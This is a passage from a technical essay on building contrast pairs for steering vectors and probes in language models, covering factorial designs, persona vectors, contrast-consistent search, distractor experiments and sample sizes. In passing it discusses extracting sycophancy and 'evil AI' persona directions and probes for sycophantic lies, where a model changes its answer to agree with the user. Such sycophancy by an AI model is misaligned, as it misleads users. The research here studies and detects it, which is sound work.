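| no (−1) | short (−1) | work (+1) |

A formal and an informal prompt for each row make eight cells instead of 16. The nuisance factors' own effects cancel within each row, as they do in any matched pair. With $\pm1$ coding for formality too, the difference that remains in a row is

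$$2\left(b_c + \sum_k x_k b_{ck} + \sum_{k<l} x_k x_l b_{ckl} + x_1 x_2 x_3\, b_{c123}\right),$$

where $b_{ck}$ is the interaction of formality with factor $k$, and the later terms are interactions with two or three factors at once. Over the four rows, each $x_k$ averages to zero, and so does each product of two. The product of all three is $+1$ in every row. The average difference is therefore $2(b_c + b_{c123})$, and it differs from the wanted effect only if the effect of formality depends on a three-way combination of capital letters, length and setting. Researchers can usually accept that risk.

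The design uses fewer cells but gives up information about the interactions. Since $x_1 = x_2 x_3$ in every row, nobody can tell whether the effect of formality depends on capital letters or on the particular combination of length and setting. For six nuisance factors, eight combinations are enough. The first three factors vary freely, and the other three equal the products $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$. With two prompts per combination, this takes 16 cells instead of 128, and again only interactions of the concept with three or more nuisance factors can bias the average.

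Removing more cells from the design is dangerous, as the Beijing statements show. They fill only four of the eight cells for truth, polarity and association. Each factor looks balanced against each of the others, but association is aliased with the interaction of truth and polarity, so an estimated direction for association would include the whole of that interaction.

### Persona vectors cross instructions with questions

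Researchers already use a crossed design to extract persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy. *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* summarises the original method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 neutral questions and pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". The target model then answered each question ten times under each system prompt. The vector is the average activation of the responses that showed the trait minus the average of those that did not. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* uses a similar crossing as a check, combining different questions with each of several system prompts that range from discouraging a trait to encouraging it.

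In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cross five pairs of instructions with 100 questions and average all 500 differences. *Persona Matters* (2026) defines a positive and a negative prompt for each of seven traits and combines both with the same 20 questions. In both designs, the effect of each question cancels, as in any matched pair, but any consistent difference in length or tone between the positive and negative instructions remains.

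The variance formula for several anchors also applies here, with instruction pairs in place of wordings and questions in place of templates. Although the design of Robertson and colleagues has 500 differences, it reduces the variance due to the instruction pairs only by a factor of five. Adding five instruction pairs would probably help more than adding 100 questions.

Persona vectors have the same weakness as the refusal example because the model writes the responses. If sycophantic answers are usually longer, the two sides of a question will usually differ in length, and an average over response tokens will include that difference.

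Filtering can undo part of the crossing. If the researcher discards some responses but keeps their partners, the two sides no longer have the same mix of questions, as with the deleted recipes earlier.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this imbalance by keeping or dropping whole pairs. A language model rates each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and a pair stays only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50. Each remaining question therefore appears on both sides, and its effect cancels. But if half of the questions are about morals and half about facts, and 90% of the moral pairs and 30% of the factual ones survive, moral questions get three quarters of the weight. The vector then mostly represents the trait as it appears in answers about morals. Averaging within each question type first would restore equal weights, as long as some pairs of both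 types survive.

### When one direction cannot serve every context

Averaging over cells gives the best single vector, but that vector fits poorly when the interaction is large. In the numerical case, a false affirmative statement needs a shift of $(4, 3)$ to reach the true ones, and a false negated statement needs $(4, -3)$. Adding $(4, 0)$ leaves both 3 away from their targets. Adding $(4, 3)$ moves affirmative statements exactly onto their target but leaves negated ones 6 away. The average squared error is 9 for the first vector and 18 for the second, and no fixed vector gets below 9. If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, as in Vicidomini's small model, the affirmative vector pushes negated statements towards the false side.

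A researcher can estimate the size of the interaction before steering. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) fits an additive model and a full model with a separate mean for each cell, and treats a small interaction share as confirmation of additivity. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) likewise splits activations for prompts with three variables into a mean, additive terms and interactions.

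For steering, it is more useful to compare the interaction with the concept's own main effect than with the total variance between cells. In the numerical case, the interaction $t_P$ accounts for $2.25/6.25 = 36\%$ of the truth-related variance. If polarity also had a main effect $b_p$ of length 10, the interaction would account for only about 2% of the variance between cells, but the affirmative direction would fail on negated statements exactly as before.

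Unlike in the example, the interaction is not always perpendicular to the main effects. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) decomposed activations for words in different grammatical roles and found that the main effects were nearly perpendicular to each other, but the interaction was not perpendicular to either. Projecting the interaction out of a steering vector would then also remove part of the concept. The study first divided each dimension by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions with very large variance would otherwise have dominated the result.

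Truth also interacts with things other than negation. Poulis and colleagues found that placing the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the direction without the question. Directions from simple facts also failed on counting tasks, such as judging whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. For harmfulness, the companion post to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that the direction may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* also found that subcategories of harmfulness do not converge to a single direction.

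Training on more varied data can still recover a direction that classifies well across domains. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained on over 40 datasets and found that their diversity mattered more than the number of examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) found that probes transferred well between five types of truth, including logical and fictional truth, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each.

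However, that general direction worked poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues measured how much each direction changed the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. These effects are small, and a test of factual questions favours directions from factual data. But one would expect this result from a large interaction, where a direction can be on the correct side of every comparison and still be a poor estimate of the shift in any particular context.

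The alternative is to use a separate vector for each context, which in the truth example means adding $2(t_G + t_P)$ to affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ to negated ones. The same four cells are enough to compute both vectors. However, this method requires detecting the context while the model is running, and getting the sign of $p$ wrong leaves a statement 6 away from its target, twice as far as the plain average would.

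## Pairs whose order is unknown

For the pairs in the earlier sections, the researcher knew which prompt was formal, true or corrigible. But a researcher who wants to know what a language model represents as true may not know the right answers, or may not want human opinions to influence the direction. The researcher can still make a pair from the question "Are cats mammals?" by ending one prompt in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of the prompts is true, but the researcher doesn't label which one.

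Let $h_i^+$ be the activation for the prompt that ends in "Yes" and $h_i^-$ the activation for the one that ends in "No", so the plus sign now marks the answer word instead of the concept. Let $\ell$ be the effect of "Yes" rather than "No", and $v$ the shift from false to true. The unknown $t_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is the right answer to question $i$ and $-1$ if "No" is. Then, apart from noise,

$$d_i = \ell + t_i v.$$

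If "Yes" is right for a share $\pi$ of the questions,

$$\mu = \ell + (2\pi - 1)\,v, \qquad C = 4\pi(1-\pi)\,vv^\top.$$

With an even split, the difference of means reflects only the answer word, and all the information about truth is in $C$. Centred PCA returns $v$, as long as truth is the largest source of variation in the differences.

This is the reverse of the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, where the behaviour was in the mean and the answer letter in the covariance. So centring, which removed the concept from the labelled pairs, is needed here to remove the answer word. The texts in the two cases could even be the same, because labels only change which member of a pair the researcher subtracts from the other.

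No extractor can determine from these pairs which sign of $v$ corresponds to "true", because replacing $v$ with $-v$ and every $t_i$ with $-t_i$ leaves all the differences unchanged.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method for such pairs is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced. It has three steps:

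1. Subtract the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from every "No" activation. This removes $\ell$.
2. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" member and $p_i^-$ for the "No" member.
3. Choose the probe with the smallest average loss, where the loss for one pair is

$$\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2.$$

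The squared bracket, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always giving 0.5, so the loss also includes a confidence term, on the right, which is small when one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, compared with 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5.

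Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and averaged the results over five language models. CCS classified 71.2% of examples correctly. Asking the models directly, and correcting for a bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, while logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition.

PCA has no explicit consistency condition, but it does almost as well as CCS on the same pairs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) credits Emmons with observing that PCA is about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. The gap is even smaller in the revised results of Burns and colleagues, where PCA scores 70.1% and CCS scores 71.2%. This suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from the pairs rather than the consistency condition.

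A short calculation by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explains why the two methods are so close. Project the two activations of a pair onto some direction and call the results $x$ and $y$. After the normalisation both average zero, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(x - y) = \mathbb{E}[x^2] + \mathbb{E}[y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[xy].$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA maximises this sum, so it favours directions with both properties, although it was not designed to.

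Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, on five datasets where the full method reached 87 to 100% accuracy. The confidence term alone still reached 81 to 100%, but the consistency term alone reached only 60 to 70%. A direction along which the activations hardly vary satisfies the consistency term trivially, because every probability stays near 0.5. The confidence term rules out that solution and also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, much as PCA would.

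### What the loss leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, and let $g_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p_i^+ = g_i$ and $p_i^- = 1 - g_i$ has the loss

$$\big[g_i - (1 - (1 - g_i))\big]^2 + \min\{g_i,\, 1 - g_i\}^2 = 0,$$

and no probe can do better. It answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

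Their second theorem shows that any probe, however unsure, can be turned into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe gives an undesired answer, the construction replaces each of the two probabilities with one minus its value. This only changes the sign of the bracket in the consistency term, and the bracket is squared, so the term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same if it is the symmetric version, which also rewards probabilities near one.

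The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Requiring a linear probe gives only limited protection, because activations often have more dimensions than there are prompts, and a linear probe can then generally fit any even split of the pairs. A probe fitted to an arbitrary split would classify new pairs at random. A property that the model represents in the same way in every pair is a more serious danger, because a probe for it also works on new pairs.

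### Banana, Shed and Alice

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews and built pairs that end by calling the review "positive" or "negative". They then appended "Banana" to both members of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both members of the rest. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, PCA classified sentiment well without the extra words, but with them it fell to chance on sentiment and separated Banana from Shed instead. CCS gave mixed results across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting point, with many runs separating the two words perfectly.

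This is surprising because both members of a pair end in the same word. Let $w_i$ be $+1$ if that word is Banana and $-1$ if it is Shed. If effects add, the word shifts both activations equally and cancels from $d_i$, as the topic of a matched pair does. CCS scores the two activations separately, so the shift remains, but a probe that reads it gives both members the same score, which the consistency term penalises.

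The word can therefore be recovered only if it changes the effect of the answer. Suppose that the step from "negative" to "positive" is $\ell + u$ before Banana and $\ell - u$ before Shed. Then

$$d_i = \ell + t_i v + w_i u,$$

and if sentiment and word are balanced and independent,

$$\mu = \ell, \qquad C = vv^\top + uu^\top.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, PCA returns the direction of the longer one. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$, it returns $(0, 1)$, which classifies the random words perfectly and the reviews at chance. The experiment thus shows that the interaction between answer and word is larger than the effect of truth. The activation comes from the last token, which is now the random word, so one possible mechanism is that the model carries the earlier answer forward differently to "Banana" than to "Shed". Laurito and colleagues also cite evidence that models have a separate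 direction for the "exclusive or" of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present.

The truth term $t_i v$ is also an interaction with the answer word, because whether "positive" is the true ending depends on both the review and that word. The method searches for anything that changes the answer word's effect, and the pairs contain no information that distinguishes truth from a distraction that also changes it.

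A more realistic version inserts "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, after an introduction that calls Alice an expert. In Chinchilla, CCS and PCA both predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Here $w_i$ is Alice's opinion, and the interaction is whether the final answer repeats her word or contradicts it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the two words match, so the result isn't evidence that the model tracks what Alice believes.

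The effect depends on the model and the dataset. When the task was to classify encyclopedia texts by topic, PCA on Chinchilla mostly found the right answer even with the random words, which showed up only along the second component. A T5 model trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and the methods detected Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion had less effect in other models. In Mistral-7B, PCA still classified 68% of the reviews correctly.

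In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the same instructions in every prompt, describing Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and right answers for other topics, while PCA remained accurate. The truth effect seems to depend on the topic here, as it depended on negation in the truth and polarity model. But Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result in three other models, so it may not be common.

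### Grouping pairs by what their members share

Laurito and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require knowing the distraction in advance. They average the two activations of each pair, cluster these averages, and apply the usual normalisation within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset.

Under the model above, the average keeps what the members share, including the main effect of Banana or Shed, and cancels $\ell$, $t_i v$ and $w_i u$. If the clusters match the two words, $w_i$ is constant within each cluster. The normalisation then subtracts $\ell + u$ from the differences in one cluster and $\ell - u$ from those in the other, leaving $t_i v$ in both. Statisticians would call this blocking, because it compares each pair only with others that have the same value of the nuisance factor.

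On reviews with random words, this raised accuracy in Mistral-7B from 51% to 81% for PCA and from 53% to 77% for CCS. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompts, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%.

The repair relies on the pair averages containing no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues acknowledge needs more study. This is a risk with movie reviews, because both members of a pair contain the same review and the model surely represents whether it is favourable. If the clusters split the reviews by sentiment, $t_i$ is constant within each cluster, and the normalisation removes the truth effect too. The improved accuracy suggests that this mostly didn't happen here, but a dataset with no stronger distraction might cluster that way.

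Blocking also can't help with a feature that every prompt shares. On a dataset of common claims and misconceptions, PCA classified 66% of the answers correctly with a plain prompt and 79% after an instruction to interpret claims literally and avoid popular myths. Clustering changed neither figure. The instruction changes $v$ itself, and we can't tell how from a dataset with only one instruction.

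### An eigenproblem for opposite scores

Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with a calculation that has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Let $X_+$ and $X_-$ hold the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations, one pair per row. From these they form two matrices:

- the displacement matrix $D = X_+ - X_-$, which contains the pair differences
- the commonality matrix $S = X_+ + X_-$, which contains what the members have in common

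A good truth direction should have large variance in $D$ and small variance in $S$. Each must be judged relative to the variance of the activations themselves, because a direction in which nothing varies has small variance everywhere. Let $X$ stack the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$. One version of the method finds the leading eigenvector of

$$D^\top D - X^\top X = -\left(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\right).$$

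Starting from $S^\top S - X^\top X$ gives the same matrix with the opposite sign, so the eigenvectors are the same in reverse order. For a unit vector $a$, the quantity to maximise is

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^N (a^\top x_i^+)(a^\top x_i^-),$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the normalised activations. It is large when partners have large scores with opposite signs.

PCA maximises the variance in $D$ alone, and a nuisance factor that nearly cancels can still win. Suppose that topic, coded as $z_i = \pm1$, gives a score of $10z_i$ in one member and $8z_i$ in the other, while truth gives $0.75t_i$ and $-0.75t_i$:

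| Direction | Variance of the difference | Contribution per pair to Schouten and Bloem's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 4 | −160 |
| Truth | 2.25 | 1.125 |

PCA chooses topic because 4 is more than 2.25. The eigenproblem rejects it because the partners' topic scores have the same sign.

Something like this probably happened at the full stop, where the first principal component had failed on three of the four datasets described earlier. These are the accuracies on the same activations from Llama-2-7B:

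| Dataset | PCA | CCS, median run | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

PCA isn't always a substitute for CCS, although the two are close on average. All three methods performed about equally well on these datasets at the answer word.

The eigenproblem wouldn't necessarily solve the Banana and Shed problem. If the interaction $u$ is perpendicular to the word's main effect, the partners' scores along $u$ are $\tfrac12\|u\|w_i$ and $-\tfrac12\|u\|w_i$. These have opposite signs, like the scores for truth, so the method still selects whichever effect is longer. It rejects the word only if the interaction lies along the word's main effect and is weaker than it, as in the topic example.

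Another limitation for steering is that the method returns only one direction, even though the separating and translating directions may differ. This happens because the two matrices lead to the same eigenvectors. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find the two directions separately and leave this to future work.

### What the eigenvalues reveal

The eigenproblem returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the members of a pair oppose each other along it. If the members of each pair differ in one feature, the first eigenvalue should stand out. Schouten and Bloem found this for Amazon reviews, but the eigenvalues were spread more evenly on datasets where CCS gave different results from run to run.

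One of these datasets, COPA, tests common sense. In a typical question, the model must choose whether the more likely effect of "The host served dinner to his guests" is that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. CCS usually performed at chance, and two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the pairs with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector and found that it separated unpleasant endings from pleasant ones. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. The model represented the answer to some extent, but the pairs also differed in sentiment, which was more prominent.

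A single large eigenvalue is weaker evidence that the pairs isolate one feature. If the wrong ending were always the unpleasant one, then $w_i = -t_i$ and the differences would be

$$d_i = \ell + t_i(v - u).$$

If truth and sentiment are aliased, meaning they always change together across the pairs, the pairs vary along only one direction. The eigenvalues would then look ideal even though that direction mixed truth with sentiment. Eigenvalues can reveal a second feature only if it varies separately from the first.

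### Information that settles the choice

A few labels can settle the sign. If a probe is 71% accurate and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 labelled pairs gives the right sign about 93% of the time. Burns and colleagues didn't have to choose a sign in their tests, because they counted whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. They also suggest a way to fix the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different clusters, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The clusters these new statements fall into then show which cluster is true. This works only if the model handles such combinations well, and labelling a few examples is simpler.

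Choosing between several eigenvectors takes somewhat more labelled pairs. With 20, a direction that is 95% accurate gets about 19 right, and a direction unrelated to truth would almost never match that with either sign. A direction that is 70% accurate, like the one for COPA, gets about 14 right. An unrelated direction does at least as well with one sign or the other about 12% of the time, so closer to 100 labels would be better in that case.

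The labelled pairs must also include cases where the competing features differ. If Alice is right in every pair, the labels fit her opinion as well as they fit the truth, however many pairs there are. A crossed design adds cases where she is wrong, so that she is right about some reviews and wrong about others among both the positive and the negative ones.

A researcher who has recorded Alice's opinion can also remove its effect without any truth labels, by centring the differences separately for each opinion. This is the clustering repair with known groups, so it doesn't depend on what the pair averages contain. It works best if Alice is right half of the time. If she is right 90% of the time, the variance of $t_i$ within each group falls from 1 to 0.36, which makes the truth direction harder to distinguish from the remaining noise. If she is always right, centring removes the effect of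 truth as well.

Schouten and Bloem extended their method to a crossed design with four versions of each statement about a city, varying the country and the presence of "not". The first three eigenvectors separated the statements by truth, by the truth of the statement without "not", and by whether they contained "not". Solving the eigenproblem required only knowing which four versions belonged together, but identifying which eigenvector matched which property still required labels.

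Better algorithms do not appear to have removed the need for such information. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a newer label-free method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no prior link between the sun and quality, and the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that most of the probing methods it tested, including CCS, still found the most salient feature instead of the one named in the prompt. They did well when the target was political leaning or toxicity, because these features were already salient. Adding labels from an easier task helped only partly. Such labels can fix the sign, but they distinguish truth from a competing feature only if that feature also varies across the easy examples.

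## How many pairs are needed, and what more pairs cannot repair

A steering vector computed from 100 contrast pairs would differ slightly if the researcher had written a different 100 pairs of the same kind. Adding pairs reduces this sampling error but not aliasing.

From here on, let $\mu$ and $C$ be the mean and covariance of the differences over all the pairs that the researcher could have written by the same recipe, and let $\hat\mu_N$ be the average over the $N$ pairs in the dataset. Write $\mu = b_c + a$, where $a$ is whatever nuisance factors contribute through their imbalance. If the pairs are independent,

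$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_N - b_c\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr} C}{N}.$$

Only the second term depends on $N$.

### What matching saves

Suppose that, in one coordinate of the activations, topic contributes variance $\tau^2$ across prompts and everything specific to a single prompt contributes $\sigma^2$. If the researcher draws positives and negatives independently, each difference includes both sources of variance from both prompts, so the mean difference over $N$ pairs has variance $2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/N$. In matched pairs the topic cancels, which leaves $2\sigma^2/N$. Independent prompts therefore need $1 + \tau^2/\sigma^2$ times as many pairs for the same precision.

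With the values from the shuffling example, $\tau^2 = 6$ and $\sigma^2 = 2$, the variances are:

| Pairs | Independent prompts | Matched pairs | Matched pairs, crossed with a nuisance | Fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 8.008 |

The fixed-anchor estimate hardly improves with more pairs because the anchor's own error never averages out. Crossing truth with negation does not reduce precision here. If half of the $N$ matched pairs are affirmative and half are negated, the average of the two truth effects has the same variance as the estimate from $N$ ordinary matched pairs, and the researcher can also estimate the interaction.

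Leaving balance to chance makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a researcher draws 100 multiple-choice questions at random from a pool in which A and B are equally often the target answer. The share of A then varies by about 5 percentage points from draw to draw, so typically a tenth of the letter direction remains in the mean. If the letter effect is three times as long as the behaviour effect, this remainder alone lowers the cosine similarity between the mean and the behaviour direction to 0.96. Choosing exactly 50 questions for each target letter removes this error without extra prompts.

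### How closely two halves agree

A researcher can estimate the sampling error by splitting the pairs into two halves of $k$ pairs each, computing a vector from each half and comparing them. Write the two vectors as $\mu + \varepsilon_1$ and $\mu + \varepsilon_2$. The errors are independent and average to zero, so the expected dot product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \varepsilon_1)^\top(\mu + \varepsilon_2)\big] = \|\mu\|^2.$$

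Each vector has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr} C/k$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the approximate cosine similarity between the halves,

$$u \approx \frac{1}{1 + c/k}, \qquad c = \frac{\operatorname{tr} C}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The approximation is good when the errors are small or spread over many directions. By the same steps, the vector from all $N$ pairs has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1 + c/N}$ with its own expectation $\mu$.

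Henry measured this agreement with 250 pairs per concept. In seven models from several families, the two halves had an average cosine similarity of 0.970, with little variation between models (0.966 to 0.975). With $k = 125$,

$$c = 125\left(\frac{1}{0.970} - 1\right) \approx 3.9,$$

and the full estimate lies at a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1 + 3.9/250} \approx 0.992$ to its expectation. One can get the same number without $c$. The Spearman–Brown formula $2u/(1+u)$ predicts how well two full-sized samples would agree, here 0.985, and its square root is 0.992. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) uses the formula in the same way to correct split-half similarities.

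The eighth model, gemma-2-2b, reached only 0.760, which gives $c \approx 39$ and a cosine similarity of 0.93 for the full estimate. Henry attributes this to Gemma-2 spreading each contrast over effectively 20 to 78 directions, compared with 3 to 14 in other families. In a companion analysis, probes trained on half of the pairs still classified the other half well, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, although the mean difference reproduced at only 0.62 to 0.90. Good classification therefore does not show that the direction is stable.

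Choosing a layer can be noisier than estimating a direction. Henry's rule for picking a layer selected the same layer in both halves of the data for only 3 of 16 concepts in gemma-2-2b. In the other models, it did so for 6 to 14 of 17 concepts, even though the directions from the two halves agreed almost perfectly.

Sampling error also makes the vector longer, since $\hat\mu_N$ has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr} C/N$. With $c = 3.9$, a vector from five pairs is about a third longer than $\mu$, and the extra length is noise. This may explain why the raw difference in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) shrank and steering improved as the number of examples grew. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, as expected if raising the strength also amplifies the noise.

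### High agreement on the wrong direction

The 0.992 figure refers to $\mu$, which may be an aliased sum. Henry's moral valence pairs used morally bad negatives instead of neutral ones, so their $\mu$ is the direction from bad to good, and estimating it more precisely does not change that.

Aliasing can even raise the agreement. Suppose that $\operatorname{tr} C = 4\|b_c\|^2$, and compare clean pairs with pairs in which every formal prompt starts with a capital letter and no informal one does. Suppose also that the capital-letter effect is perpendicular to the formality effect and has the same norm.

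| Pairs | Similarity to formality: clean | Similarity to formality: aliased | Agreement of halves: clean | Agreement of halves: aliased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.71 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

Ten clean pairs give a better estimate than a thousand aliased ones. The aliased pairs still agree more closely at every sample size, because the capital letter lengthens $\mu$ without adding variation between pairs.

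The check can also fail to detect wrong labels. In Henry's exfiltration data, 72% of the pairs had swapped labels. If the correctly labelled pairs had $c = 3.9$, the swaps would raise $c$ to about 24. The directions estimated from two halves of 125 pairs each would still agree at 0.84, but both would point the wrong way.

### Eight hundred recordings and ten speakers

The formulas apply to independent pairs, and pairs that share a template, an author or a speaker are not independent. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. There were 800 recordings per emotion, but only ten speakers. When Kuli split the recordings into two halves with five speakers each, the two "angry" vectors had a cosine similarity of just 0.65, and the two "happy" vectors 0.60. The "angry" vector from one half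 was almost as close to the other half's "surprise" vector (0.60) as to its "angry" vector.

For $J$ speakers with $n$ recordings each, the squared error of the mean is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr} S}{J} + \frac{\operatorname{tr} W}{Jn},$$

where $S$ is the covariance between speakers and $W$ the covariance between recordings by the same speaker. More recordings reduce only the second term. If the first dominates, the speaker is the unit to count, so $k = 5$ and $c = 5(1/0.65 - 1) \approx 2.7$ for "angry". Bringing that vector to a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its expectation would then take about 25 speakers.

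A random split of the recordings would have put all ten speakers in both halves and hidden the problem. Randomly splitting contrast pairs written from a handful of templates would likewise put the same templates in both halves and hide the problem.

### How quickly vectors converge, and when that helps

Braun studied convergence on 36 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. For each dataset, Braun compared a reference vector computed from 500 pairs with vectors from random subsets, 25 of each size. Most datasets passed a cosine similarity of 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, so Braun considers about 150 pairs enough for most of them.

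These similarities are slightly too high, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. For a subset of $n$ out of $M$ pairs, the expected similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c/M}{1 + c/n}}.$$

A dataset that only just reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95 with 150 pairs therefore has $c \approx 24$, and its vector from 150 pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the expected vector. This correction is too small to change Braun's advice.

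Braun and colleagues report that using more pairs made the vector for each type of prompt more stable, but different types still gave different directions. With 5 to 30 pairs, the vectors varied too much to show any difference between the seven types. With 200 to 500 pairs, resampled vectors of one type had cosine similarities above 0.99, though this may be partly because large samples from the same dataset overlap. Vectors from different types, computed from the same questions, had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86.

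The ratio $c$ also determines how well the individual differences agree. If they have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity is about $1/(1+c)$ between two differences and about $1/\sqrt{1+c}$ between a difference and the mean. For $c = 3.9$ these values are 0.21 and 0.45, so a vector from a single pair is usually a poor estimate even in an easy case. Braun found that datasets with better agreement converge faster, which is largely a mathematical consequence of both depending on $c$.

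Braun trained each vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. Across the 36 datasets, those whose differences agreed more closely with their mean tended to show larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering lowered the model's preference for the target answer. Steering lowered that preference on about a third of all prompts, and on 3% to 50% of prompts in individual datasets.

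More pairs would probably not rescue many of those prompts. The squared distance between a pair's own difference and the steering vector averages

$$\operatorname{tr} C + \|\mu - \hat\mu_N\|^2,$$

and extra pairs shrink only the second term. When $c = 24$, the second term is already just 0.4% of the first at 250 pairs. Some of $\operatorname{tr} C$ may come from the answer letter rather than the behaviour, and all of this evidence comes from one model and one question format.

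### PCA needs a gap, and probes need a penalty

The stability of PCA depends on the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the others. Call the two largest $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. If the coordinates vary independently, the top eigenvector tilts towards the second by a random angle with variance of approximately

$$\frac{\kappa_1\kappa_2}{N(\kappa_1 - \kappa_2)^2}.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\mu = (3, 0)$ and the variance along the first coordinate is 1, so uncentred PCA has an eigenvalue of 10 along the concept. The table gives the number of pairs that keeps the typical tilt to 5 degrees:

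| Variance along the second coordinate | Difference of means | Uncentred PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 150 |
| 8 | 120 | 2,600 |
| 9 | 130 | 12,000 |

Once the second variance exceeds 10, more pairs only make PCA converge more closely on the wrong direction. Henry found signs of such a bias when comparing uncentred PCA with the difference of means on 17 concepts in six models. The two directions usually had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and classified almost equally well. Where the similarity fell below 0.90, PCA's AUROC was lower by 0.139 on average. If sampling error were the cause, the overall gap should have narrowed as training pairs increased from 10 to 200, but it did not.

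A small gap also magnifies numerical error, which is how repeng's unseeded solver could return different vectors for identical inputs. bamdad explains that the solver's default setting switches to a randomised algorithm when activations have more than 500 numbers, which is the case for practically every language model. The documentation for scikit-learn, the Python library that provides the solver, recommends passing an integer seed for reproducible results. The exact solver is the better remedy, because a fixed seed makes the error repeatable but does not reduce it.

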